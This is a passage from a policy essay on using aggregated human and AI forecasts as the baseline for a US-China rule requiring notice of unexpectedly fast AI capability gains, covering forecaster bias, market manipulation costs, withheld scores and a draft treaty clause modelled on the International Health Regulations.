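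Backdated forecasts could provide many more errors for recalibration, but a recent model's training data may already include what happened in 2025, and a model trained before then isn't the one that would forecast next year. A thousand backdated forecasts for 2025 would also all be about the same year of AI progress, so their errors would be closely related.

On ordinary questions, the best AI programs are now about as accurate as top human forecasters. ForecastBench compares AI programs with superforecasters on subjects such as economic data and world events. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that programs from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The test for a difference in accuracy between Cassi's program and the superforecasters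 gave a p-value of 0.41, and researchers usually require a value below 0.05 to conclude that two things differ.

Metaculus also found a statistical tie. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Choosing good bots still matters, since a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by about 12 points.

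Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by superforecasters, disputes the ForecastBench result. The superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, mostly alone and with little chance to update them, whereas Good Judgment's forecasters normally work in teams and revise often. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment also objects to the questions, including one on whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo.

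Programs may copy the market, which is an important objection to using their forecasts as a baseline. On questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, ForecastBench shows entrants a recent price or crowd forecast. GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices and crowd forecasts. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 sets of forecasts with the market's forecast on the day they were due. After allowing for the number of comparisons, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

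ForecastBench also runs some simpler models with and without the market's forecast. Dominus found that these models typically scored 68.1 with the forecast and 51.5 without it, on a scale where answering 50% every time scores 50. Copying the market's forecast would have scored about 70.9. The top entries have search tools that these models lack, so they may do much better without the market's forecast. But most AI benchmarks have no market, and where one exists, a program that follows it will repeat its mistakes.

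ForecastBench also provides little evidence about alarm thresholds, because it scores probabilities for yes-or-no questions. In July the institute was still planning to add questions about percentiles. A program could match superforecasters at estimating the chance of a rate cut and still misjudge the 95th percentile of a benchmark score.

### Do the programs underestimate AI too?

Aggregated forecasts probably underestimate AI progress. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year, even though the AI forecasters do well on other subjects. In the summer of 2026, the forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. Claude was even further off on the Riemann hypothesis.

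These examples are striking, but they are too few to measure a bias, and an outcome given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. Alexander reports that some experts don't think there is a problem. A fairer test would have several programs forecast every benchmark in a fixed list and publish the percentile of each result, including the unsurprising ones.

Programs may well share people's errors, because they learn from what people have written, including years of forecasts that were too low, and use the same charts of current scores. A model also learns about AI mainly from documents written before it existed, so unless it searches carefully, it may underestimate what current models can do.

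Programs built on the developers' own models also have a conflict of interest, so they lack the independence that Sarma and colleagues call for. If Claude produces the baseline, Anthropic's next result is judged against a forecast from Anthropic's own model. A company that wanted to avoid notices could train its model to forecast faster progress, and outsiders would struggle to tell this from a real improvement in forecasting. xAI and Google DeepMind, which both have programs near the top of ForecastBench, could do the same.

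Using several models would limit any one developer's influence on the baseline. Metaculus already runs major AI models with one fixed prompt on most of its open questions (Metaculus, *FutureEval*, 2026). If the baseline were the median of three such forecasts, each from a different developer's model, no single developer could raise it above the higher of the other two forecasts. This would not help if all three forecasts were too low for the same reason.

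The parties could instead agree on an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and each keep an identical copy. No developer could then change the forecaster after the agreement, and either side could rerun it to check the baseline. But a company could also test announcements and technical reports on its own copy, find the ones that raised the forecast most, and publish them just before the baseline date.

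## Are aggregated forecasts neutral between rival states and companies?

Forecasters outside the AI companies have no model of their own to defend, which is the main reason for using them. But a government might still distrust their forecasts if most of them live in a rival country or depend on the same donor, or if some have already seen the result. Once a forecast determines who has to send a notice, companies and governments also have a motive to tamper with it.

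### Where the forecasters live and work

LEAP's 339 experts are 119 specialists in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies and 68 economists. Murphy and colleagues found that these groups' forecasts rarely differed by much. Of 408 comparisons between groups, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. A modest difference could easily go undetected in groups this small, but replacing economists with engineers probably wouldn't change the baseline much.

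The panel is much less balanced geographically. In the first survey, 67% of the experts lived in North America. Murphy and colleagues weight the answers towards a target of 60% from North America, 23% from Europe, 14% from Asia and 3% from elsewhere, but that target only reflects the people they first invited. They found economists partly through a panel of American experts, and later through conferences in the United States or online. The policy organisations that supplied the most respondents are all American, British or Canadian. The list of AI companies included Alibaba and DeepSeek, but the weights don't distinguish between countries, so the panel could meet its target for Asia without including anyone who works in China.

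Surveys by AI Impacts suggest that nationality can matter a great deal. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 352 machine learning researchers in 2016 about when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median forecast was 28 years among those with first degrees from China and 76 years among those with first degrees from the United States. Such machines arriving in 2060 would be 16 years later than the first forecast and 32 years earlier than the second.

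Many of the Asian respondents had since moved abroad, so the survey doesn't show what researchers working in China thought. The gap also varied widely when the survey asked about particular jobs:

| Job that machines could automate | Median for people educated in Asia | Median for people educated in North America |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10.2 years | 10.6 years |
| Retail salesperson | 10.0 years | 20.2 years |
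| Surgeon | 31.4 years | 41.0 years |
| AI researcher | 109.0 years | 123.6 years |
| Every occupation | 104.2 years | 168.6 years |

Grace and colleagues report that, in the 2023 survey, respondents educated in Asia put the arrival of machines that outperform people at every task 11 years earlier than other respondents did. The difference may well be smaller for forecasts of next year's benchmark scores, because everyone can look at the same recent results, but these surveys didn't test that.

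The response rate to the 2023 survey was also lower in Asia, at 84% of the average. One reason may be that the payment service couldn't pay everyone the $50 reward, and researchers in some countries could only give it to charity. This probably had little effect on the forecast. About 39% of those who answered the question about human-level machines had studied in Asia. If the true share among invited researchers was 46%, correcting for it would bring the forecast forward by roughly 7% of 11 years, or less than a year. Using respondents from only one region would have a much larger effect.

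LEAP appears to have no Chinese counterpart whose forecasts could be compared with the American ones. *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) surveyed opinion in China, but a baseline requires forecasts of specific scores by specific dates.

### Choosing a group means choosing a baseline

In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked three groups about METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate. Their medians were:

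| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | American public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year when it reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

The groups almost agreed about a deadline eight months away but differed by up to nine years on the longer-range question. If AI reached eight hours in 2029, that would be a year later than the superforecasters' median forecast, a year earlier than the experts' and eight years earlier than the public's. A government that wanted a low baseline couldn't reliably get one by choosing superforecasters, because they expected slower progress than the experts in the XPT but faster progress here.

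A group's attitude to AI might also affect its forecasts. According to Epoch AI, three-quarters of AI Digest's respondents gave more than a 10% chance that human-level machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the question's wording.

However, LEAP provides some evidence that such worries matter little. About 28% of its experts had ties to Effective Altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 14% of the people invited. The definition was broad, counting anyone whose work focused on AI safety. When Murphy and colleagues gave these experts less weight to match their share of the people invited, the combined forecasts didn't change meaningfully.

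The choice of questions may be less neutral than the answers. Epoch AI describes AI Digest's survey as tracking "something akin to an 'AI 2027 worldview'", in which AI speeds up AI research and creates serious dangers. About half the survey was therefore about benchmarks related to that research. The survey had no questions about robots, so a sudden leap in robotics by one country's companies wouldn't trigger an alarm based on it.

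### One foundation behind several forecasts

Open Philanthropy, an American foundation that supports a lot of AI safety work, helped pay for LEAP and the 2023 AI Impacts survey. It also funded Steinhardt's contest and commissioned the 2019 Metaculus tournament. LEAP's other funder was Craig Falls, an individual donor, and the AI Impacts survey's other funder was the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

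Chinese negotiators could reasonably object to a baseline that depends heavily on one American foundation. But there is little sign that its money has made the forecasts more alarming. Most of the benchmark forecasts it paid for underestimated progress, whereas a funder worried about AI might be expected to encourage predictions of rapid progress. It is harder to rule out that the foundation influences which questions people study and which projects survive. If it stopped funding the forecasts, two governments that had based a treaty on them could lose their baseline.

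Forecasting organisations also have interests. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects to how the Forecasting Research Institute summarised a LEAP survey on when AI would outperform superforecasters, and argues that the full report "tells a very different story". Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in how the survey is summarised. Governments can avoid such disputes by using the published numbers instead of anyone's summary.

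### People who already know the result

Like the forecaster who skipped the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's score early, several LEAP panelists decline to answer questions because they have inside information. Of the panel's 76 industry experts, 20 work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and they should abstain more often the better they know an unreleased model.

Readers of Steinhardt's 2023 assessment argued about whether the forecaster had been right to skip the question. One thought insiders should trade on what they know, because the purpose of a prediction market is to be accurate. Another replied that employees and outside testers have a duty to keep secrets, and that breaking it wrongs the company that trusted them, whether or not it makes the market more accurate.

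A notification rule makes insider trading more tempting, or at least more consequential. The results that should trigger a notification are also the ones that pay insiders the most. The invented forecast from earlier gave a 5% chance of a score above 73%, so a contract that pays $1 for such a score should cost about 5 cents. An employee who has already seen a model score 76% can turn each dollar into about $20.

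If insiders bought the contract until it cost 30 cents, and the parties then recorded their baseline, a score of 76% might no longer count as unexpected. The other government would see that traders expected a higher score, but it wouldn't learn which company had made the advance or what else the model could do.

### How many accounts would it take?

A company or government has an incentive to push the forecast up before the parties record it if it wants its own gain to look ordinary, or down if it wants a rival to have to report.

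This would be easy on a Metaculus question that few people answer, because the newest predictions count most. On a question with 17 forecasters, like the one about AI solving a Millennium Problem, five new accounts would have more than half the total weight and could set the combined forecast to any value. With 100 forecasters, it would take 13 accounts. Metaculus could remove fake accounts, and honest forecasters could answer again, but neither would help if the accounts appeared an hour before the deadline.

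An ordinary median, which counts everyone equally, is harder to move. Suppose *h* people answer honestly and *k* others all give very high answers. The combined median then moves from the middle of the honest answers to their percentile number

50 + 50*k*/*h*.

The LEAP experts' median forecast for FrontierMath in 2030 was 75%, and 23% of the experts expected at least 90%. If all 339 experts answered, a manipulator would have to add about 183 people forecasting at least 90% to raise the median to 90%.

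LEAP chooses its own members, which makes this very difficult. Invitees could recommend others, but the people they recommended had to meet LEAP's usual criteria or have enough academic citations. AI Digest's open survey doesn't screen respondents by career or publications. Adding about 227 fake respondents to 421 honest ones would move its median to the same percentile.

### The price of moving a market

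On a prediction market, a manipulator needs money. Some markets have an automated trader that always offers to sell, raising its price a little after each purchase. Under one well-known formula, pushing the price of a contract from *p* to *p*′ dollars costs

*b* ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*′)),

where *b* is an amount that the market's operator chooses. A larger *b* makes the price harder to move.

In the invented forecast, a score of 76% was at the 97th percentile, so a contract that pays $1 for a score above 76% should cost 3 cents. Suppose *b* is $1,000. A company that expects to score 76% can push the price to 5.5 cents for about $26, plus a few dollars to keep the prices of similar contracts consistent. That moves its score to the 94.5th percentile, so a 95% rule no longer flags it. If *b* were $1 million, the company would spend about $26,000, which is still trivial for a large AI company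 or a government.

The usual reply is that manipulation attracts bets that correct it. Traders who know better can profit from a distorted price, so the manipulator ends up paying them to study the question. This should work well against large distortions. If someone pushed the contract to 30 cents, a trader who still put the chance of the high score at 3% could pay 70 cents to bet against it, with an expected payout of 97 cents and an expected return of 39%.

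At 5.5 cents, the same bet would return only 2.6%, too little to attract many traders. This small distortion is enough for the manipulator, because the score has to move just over two percentiles to avoid triggering the alarm.

In a market with a 95% rule, correcting bets protect better against attempts to make a rival's gain look unexpected than against attempts to hide one's own progress. Suppose the true chance of a very high score is 5% and a manipulator pushes the contract down to 3 cents. Other traders can then pay 3 cents for a contract worth 5 cents on average. Their expected return is 67%, although they will usually lose the bet.

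Companies can also try to raise expectations by talking, and the Google DeepMind remark about a Millennium problem seems to have swayed some LEAP respondents. But Murphy and colleagues found that the panel's median expert expected much slower progress than the leaders of the top AI companies, who predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029.

### Scores that developers can hold back

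Most benchmark questions depend on scores that developers publish or on tests of models they have released. A military laboratory that publishes no scores and releases no models can't trigger an alarm, however good its models are.

Expected secrecy also affects forecasts. AI Digest's respondents often expected companies to hold back high Cybench scores, and Epoch AI suspects that a similar belief slightly lowered the respondents' forecasts for OpenAI's rating of biological and other weapons risks.

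Suppose forecasters expect the best model to score about 75% on a hacking test, with a standard deviation of 8 points, but see a 40% chance that its developer will keep the result secret, which would leave the best published score at 40%. Their median forecast for the best published score is then about 67%, even though nobody expects a worse model. If the company does publish a score of 75%, it beats the median by 8 points, although the model did as well as forecasters expected.

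In this example, the 95th percentile falls only from 88% to 86%. A 95% rule is therefore fairly robust to forecasters' doubts about publication, but it can't detect a score that nobody publishes.

Developers also control when they publish. Suppose a question closes on 31 December and the parties record the next year's baseline on 15 January. If a company announces a record score on 5 January, the score comes too late to count for the old question, and forecasters will have seen it before they answer the new one. The company can therefore avoid an alarm by withholding a score for a few weeks at most.

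When public data are missing, LEAP can settle a question by asking its panelists for their best estimate of the true value on the deadline. This would make LEAP less dependent on developers, but the panelists would then be judging their own forecasts, so a government that distrusted those forecasts would have no more reason to trust the panel's judgment of the result.

### The country in the lead sends the notices

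Nobody seems to have designed these forecasts to favour either government, and the forecasters' professions and worries about AI have had little visible effect on the numbers. In that sense the forecasts are reasonably neutral, and certainly more so than one from a developer or a ministry. But most of the institutions and funding behind them are American, and questions with few forecasters or markets with little trading have little protection against someone determined to move them.

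Even a forecast that nobody has tampered with can affect the United States and China differently. Most benchmark questions are about the best score in the world, and American companies have set nearly all the recent records. If the forecasts are too low, Washington will therefore have to send notices for most of the false alarms. A Chinese model could triple the previous best Chinese score without triggering a notice, as long as it stayed below the American record.

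Beijing might then be happy with forecasters who expect slow progress, while Washington might prefer more optimistic ones. Their preferences would reverse if China took the lead. The parties could reduce this conflict by asking separate questions about the best American and Chinese models, but they would need forecasters who know the Chinese laboratories well.

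## How would a notification rule built on forecasts work?

Governments already have to report "unexpected" events under the *International Health Regulations (2005)*, a binding agreement among almost all the world's states. When an outbreak, a chemical leak or a similar event occurs, the country concerned must ask four questions:

1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
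3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the country must notify the World Health Organization (WHO). The Government of Canada's *Canada and the International Health Regulations* lists a limit of 48 hours to assess an urgent event and another 24 to send the notice.

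The regulations give non-binding examples of "unusual or unexpected" events. An event is unusual if, for instance, its cause is unknown, the cases are more severe than expected, or the disease doesn't normally occur in that area or season. It is unexpected if the country had already eliminated the disease or had never reported it. WHO's guidance for national officials adds worked scenarios, according to the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO). Countries must always report smallpox, wild polio, SARS and new subtypes of human influenza, without this assessment, because they count as inherently unusual or unexpected, according to PAHO.

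The regulations also require countries to be able to detect disease or death "above expected levels for the particular time and place". Epidemiologists can often estimate the expected level from earlier years, for example by using influenza cases from previous Januaries to estimate this January's. AI records have no seasons to compare, so the expected level would have to come from a forecast.

### Do countries apply the phrase alike?

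In *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*, Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues (2011) sent descriptions of ten invented events to the national offices that handle these notices, and 142 countries replied. On six events, between 76% and 91% of the offices thought WHO should receive a notice. On the other four, the majority was only 54% to 60%.

One of those four was the local appearance of *Klebsiella* bacteria that no antibiotic could treat. Most offices considered this serious, so the decision depended on whether it was also unusual or unexpected, which they disagreed about. Haustein and colleagues write that growing drug resistance could, "somewhat cynically, be called expected", even though this case would have been unusual at the time. A government could say the same about nearly any AI advance, since everyone expects AI to improve.

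In *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (2012), Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues tested the four questions on 175 real events. One investigator answered them using only what people knew at the time, and three experts then judged each event with hindsight. The rule would have caught 44 of the 46 events that mattered internationally, but it would have produced 80 unnecessary notices. The investigator and the experts agreed on international spread 81% of the time, but on unusualness only 58%. Edelstein and colleagues consider the unnecessary notices acceptable as long as countries send few notices overall.

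In *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations*, Anema, Druyts and colleagues (2012) surveyed 133 of the national offices, and half said numerical thresholds for each disease would make the questions easier to use.

A recorded forecast would give AI officials such a threshold.

### What the European Union asks companies to forecast

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, already includes forecasts. A company's estimate of when it will exceed its highest risk tier so far can be a probability distribution and "may take into account aggregate forecasts, surveys, and other estimates produced with other providers".

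The Code therefore permits companies to use aggregated forecasts but doesn't require them to. It is also unclear whether a survey by outsiders, such as LEAP, would count, or only forecasts that companies produce together. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* reports that the European Commission is considering aggregate forecasts across the industry, covering trends such as computing capacity and algorithmic efficiency. Such forecasts could help regulators plan, but a baseline also needs forecasts of capability.

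None of these forecasting provisions requires a company to report a model because it arrived earlier than estimated. A separate provision comes closer by requiring a company to reassess its safety framework if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate, for example because a model has developed "materially changed capabilities". If the company then updates the framework, it must give the EU's AI Office access to the new version within five business days. But this depends on how much the model and its risks have changed, so the provision would cover a large gain even if everyone predicted it and might not cover a small, unexpected one.

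The proposed treaty to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence uses fixed thresholds, and the planned alert line between Washington and Beijing has no public definition of a reportable incident. Neither makes unexpected AI progress a reason to report, so two governments that wanted such a rule would have to write most of it from scratch.

### A draft clause

A simple version might read:

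By 1 December each year, a panel records its forecasts of the best score any AI model will have reached on each listed test by the end of each quarter of the following year. If a government learns that a model developed on its territory has scored above the 95th percentile of the panel's forecast for the current quarter, it notifies the other government within 72 hours.

The list of tests determines which models the rule covers. In Costa's record of 62 AI systems, 26 of the 27 closed systems had a METR time horizon, but none of the 35 open-weight systems did. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek release many of their models with open weights, so a rule that relied only on METR's published results could miss much of China's progress. For each test, the clause would also have to specify which tools a model may use and how much computing power it may use to answer. Otherwise a company could avoid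 a notice by testing its model with fewer tools or less computing power.

The two governments could each appoint half of one panel, or each could have its own. With separate panels, they would have to decide whether a result must pass one threshold or both. If each panel's threshold flags 5% of gains, a rule that requires both will flag at most 5%, and a rule that requires either will flag between 5% and 10%.

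The panel records its forecasts on 1 December, before the previous year's forecasts expire, so a company can't avoid an alarm by holding back a score until early January. That score would be compared with a forecast made a month before the announcement.

Fixing all four quarterly forecasts at once also keeps the panel from raising the thresholds during the year as progress speeds up. But four checks a year can cause more false alarms than one, so the governments might prefer a percentile somewhat above the 95th. They should ask the panel directly for whichever percentile they choose, because LEAP's usual questions stop at the 75th.

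Disputes would mostly be about whether a score is valid, for example when a model may have seen the problems in training. Under the health regulations, countries first try to settle a dispute by negotiation. They can then agree to refer it to the head of WHO, and they can accept binding arbitration in advance. When WHO convenes an emergency committee about an outbreak, the affected country may present its views but may not ask to postpone the meeting. The United States and China have no equivalent of WHO for AI, but they could name a small technical committee in advance and agree that a government must send the notice before disputing the score.

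That order would be easier to accept if a notice carried no blame. The EU's Code states that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", and an AI agreement could include a similar sentence about unexpected gains. Health officials worry about how others will react even when no one is accused. In the survey by Anema and colleagues, 31% feared that contacting a neighbouring country early might needlessly alarm its government. About 40% of the offices needed clearance from two or three people or offices before they could notify WHO. A 72-hour deadline for AI would therefore work only if the governments decided beforehand who could approve a notice.

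Tests also change while forecasts about them are still open. By Costa's estimate, a fourfold increase on the old version of METR's time horizon test could correspond to anything from a 4.1-fold to a 6.9-fold increase on the new one. He calculates that it would take about 31 systems to reliably detect a 10% distortion. The safest arrangement is to continue testing record-breaking models on the old version until every forecast about it has expired.

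The parties should replace a saturated test once the 95th percentile of its forecast reaches about 99%. If they add the replacement a year before it counts toward the rule, forecasters can see how quickly scores rise when developers start working on it. This should reduce the large errors that forecasts tend to have on new benchmarks.

### A year-end forecast nearly reached in May

LEAP's spring 2026 survey shows why the dates in the clause matter. The median expert expected the METR time horizon at an 80% success rate to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of the year, more than eight months away. But METR's result for Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, 18 days after the survey opened, was already 3.1 hours, so the record had risen by about 84% of the expected gain.

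A rule with only a year-end threshold would not have required a notice, because the 3.1-hour result was below the experts' median forecast for December and therefore below their 95th percentile.

A month-by-month path gives a different answer. If the record had grown at a constant rate from 1.5 hours to 3.4, it would have been about 1.6 hours on 8 May and reached 3.1 only in early December. Turning this path into alarm thresholds requires assumptions about how uncertain the experts were. The thresholds in the table are based on the assumptions that the experts' 95th percentile for the end of the year was 7 hours and that their uncertainty grew from 20 April in proportion to the square root of the time elapsed.

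| Date | Median on the path | 95th percentile | Would 3.1 hours trigger a notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours | Yes |
| 30 June | 1.9 hours | 2.8 hours | Yes |
| 31 July | 2.1 hours | 3.3 hours | No |
| 31 December | 3.4 hours | 7.0 hours | No |

On this path, a 3.1-hour model would have been unexpected until about 20 July and unremarkable afterwards.

But AI records stay flat for weeks and then jump when someone tests a new model, so a doubling within 18 days is much more likely than the table implies. With the same assumed 95th percentile, the experts would have put the chance of a record of at least 3.1 hours by the end of the year at about 58%. If the jump was equally likely to come on any day, it had a 4% chance of coming by 8 May and 16% by 30 June. A rule with daily thresholds would then have narrowly required a notice, while one with quarterly thresholds, like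 the draft clause, would not have.

The same median forecast can make the Mythos result either extremely surprising or fairly ordinary, depending on how an analyst fills in the forecast for the months before December. Rather than leave this to an analyst, the parties should ask the panel for a 95th percentile at each quarterly date, so that forecasters can allow for sudden leaps themselves.

Panelists who answered in the survey's last three days could also have known the Mythos result. If they made up a fifth of the panel and all gave high numbers, the reported median would be the 62.5th percentile of the earlier answers. For a baseline, the organisers should log when each person answers and discard any answer given after a new record.

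METR's estimates are also so uncertain that the interval around an estimate could easily include an alarm threshold. The clause should specify whether the central estimate or the lower end of the interval has to pass the threshold. Using the central estimate would give earlier warnings but more false alarms.

### Models that outsiders haven't seen

Even under a month-by-month rule, Beijing would have learned little about Mythos from a notice Washington sent on 8 May, because anyone could read METR's result that day. Anthropic had the model before METR published the result. A notice is useful mainly while a model is still private, but a public forecasting question can't resolve on the model's results until they are published.

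A numerical threshold helps because a company can apply it without waiting for a question to resolve. The company tests its model privately, compares the score with the forecast's recorded 95th percentile, and tells its government if the score is higher. The government could then name only the test and the percentile in its notice, without revealing how the model works.

However, the forecast must then cover private models as well as public ones. Say forecasters expect the best public score on the Epoch Capabilities Index to rise by 15 points in a year, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If companies' private models are four months ahead, those models' scores are already about 5 points higher, which is one standard deviation. Applying the public threshold to private scores would raise the alarm rate from 5% to 26%, even if the forecasters were perfectly calibrated.

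The panel should therefore forecast the best score of any model, released or not, as the draft clause requires. But forecasters can't learn from their mistakes if the results stay secret. The governments could publish the private scores a year later, when they would be less sensitive, and use them to check the panel's calibration.

The rule would also have to require companies to run the tests, since a company that never tests its model has nothing to report. Companies that sign the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* carry out light evaluations throughout a model's development, at points they can define by time, computing power or stage of training. A notification rule could add a few agreed tests at the same points.

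Benchmark scores leave out some of the most useful information. Sarma and colleagues consider AI's contribution to AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains, and they think the top laboratories are best placed to track it. They expect companies to resist sharing these figures unless their competitors do too, and suggest industry commitments or information-sharing agreements that governments help arrange.

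Private tests are hard to use between rivals. An unreleased Chinese model can be tested on an American organisation's secret problems only if the Chinese company gives the organisation access to the model or the organisation sends the company the problems. Neither side is likely to agree. Each government could instead hold its own copy of a jointly written test, but it would have to be trusted not to share the problems with its companies.

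Such a rule would not force a government to send a notice that would embarrass it or reveal strategically valuable information. Even in public health, where most countries gain from early warnings, a WHO audit in 2009 found that the national offices were "not yet a major source of early information". Haustein and colleagues suggest weak surveillance, poor communication within countries, and political and economic concerns as possible reasons. A government with a secret lead in AI would have a stronger motive to stay silent than most health ministries do.

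### One question among several

As the only trigger, a forecast has the advantage that both sides can check it, but it says nothing about danger. The health regulations suggest combining it with other questions. An AI version might require a notice if the answer to at least two of these is yes:

1. Did the result pass the 95th percentile of the recorded forecast?
2. Could the capability cause serious harm, for example through hacking or biological weapons?
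3. Could other people soon obtain the model, because its developer has released the weights or someone has stolen them?
4. Has the model caused a serious incident or a near miss?

A surprising score in recognising video clips would no longer trigger a notice, because surprise alone would not be enough. A large and surprising gain in virology would trigger one, and so would a powerful hacking model with open weights, even if forecasters had predicted its score exactly.

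The four questions would still miss a system that could automate AI research, arrived on schedule and stayed inside the company that built it, unless officials judged that it could cause serious harm and someone was about to steal it. The health regulations cover such cases with a list of diseases that countries must always report. An AI agreement could have a similar list, perhaps beginning with the automation of more than half of AI research, which Sarma and colleagues suggest as a reason for governments to revise their plans.

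Combining questions also reduces false alarms from low forecasts. Of the 18 AI results on record, 22% exceeded the forecast's 95th percentile. If a fifth of all gains were in dangerous fields, and those gains were no more surprising than others, about 4% of gains would be both surprising and dangerous. The other pairs of questions would add some notices, but those wouldn't depend on the forecasters.

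Asking whether a gain was unexpected helps only if a reasonable share of gains were expected. *Public Health Events' Assessment*, a study of alerts that WHO shared with countries between 2007 and 2022, found that about 88% of events linked to WHO's European Region counted as unusual or unexpected, 66% as serious, and 60% as both. About nine in ten serious events therefore met both criteria, so asking whether they were unusual or unexpected excluded very few of them. WHO had already selected these events for an alert, which partly explains the high figures. But if AI forecasts were two spreads too low, 64% of gains would exceed the 95th percentile, and the forecast would likewise do little to narrow down the dangerous ones.

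The question about danger would also bring back the disagreements that a numerical forecast avoids. When Edelstein and colleagues compared their investigator's answers with the experts', they agreed on seriousness only 50% of the time, even less often than on unusualness. Two governments could limit these disagreements by defining danger through tests as well. In October 2025, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) proposed a similar "dual-trigger" framework that combines a model's capabilities with its results on safety benchmarks.

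For the most worrying results, the forecast might still determine whether one government must notify the other. If an unreleased model becomes much better at hacking, both governments would probably agree that it is dangerous, even while it is secure and has caused no incident. The duty to notify would then depend only on the forecast, just as the decision about *Klebsiella* depended on whether the case was unexpected. At the alarm rate seen so far, about one such gain in five would lead to a notice. Most of those notices might well be false alarms, but with only a few dangerous gains a year, two governments could investigate each one.
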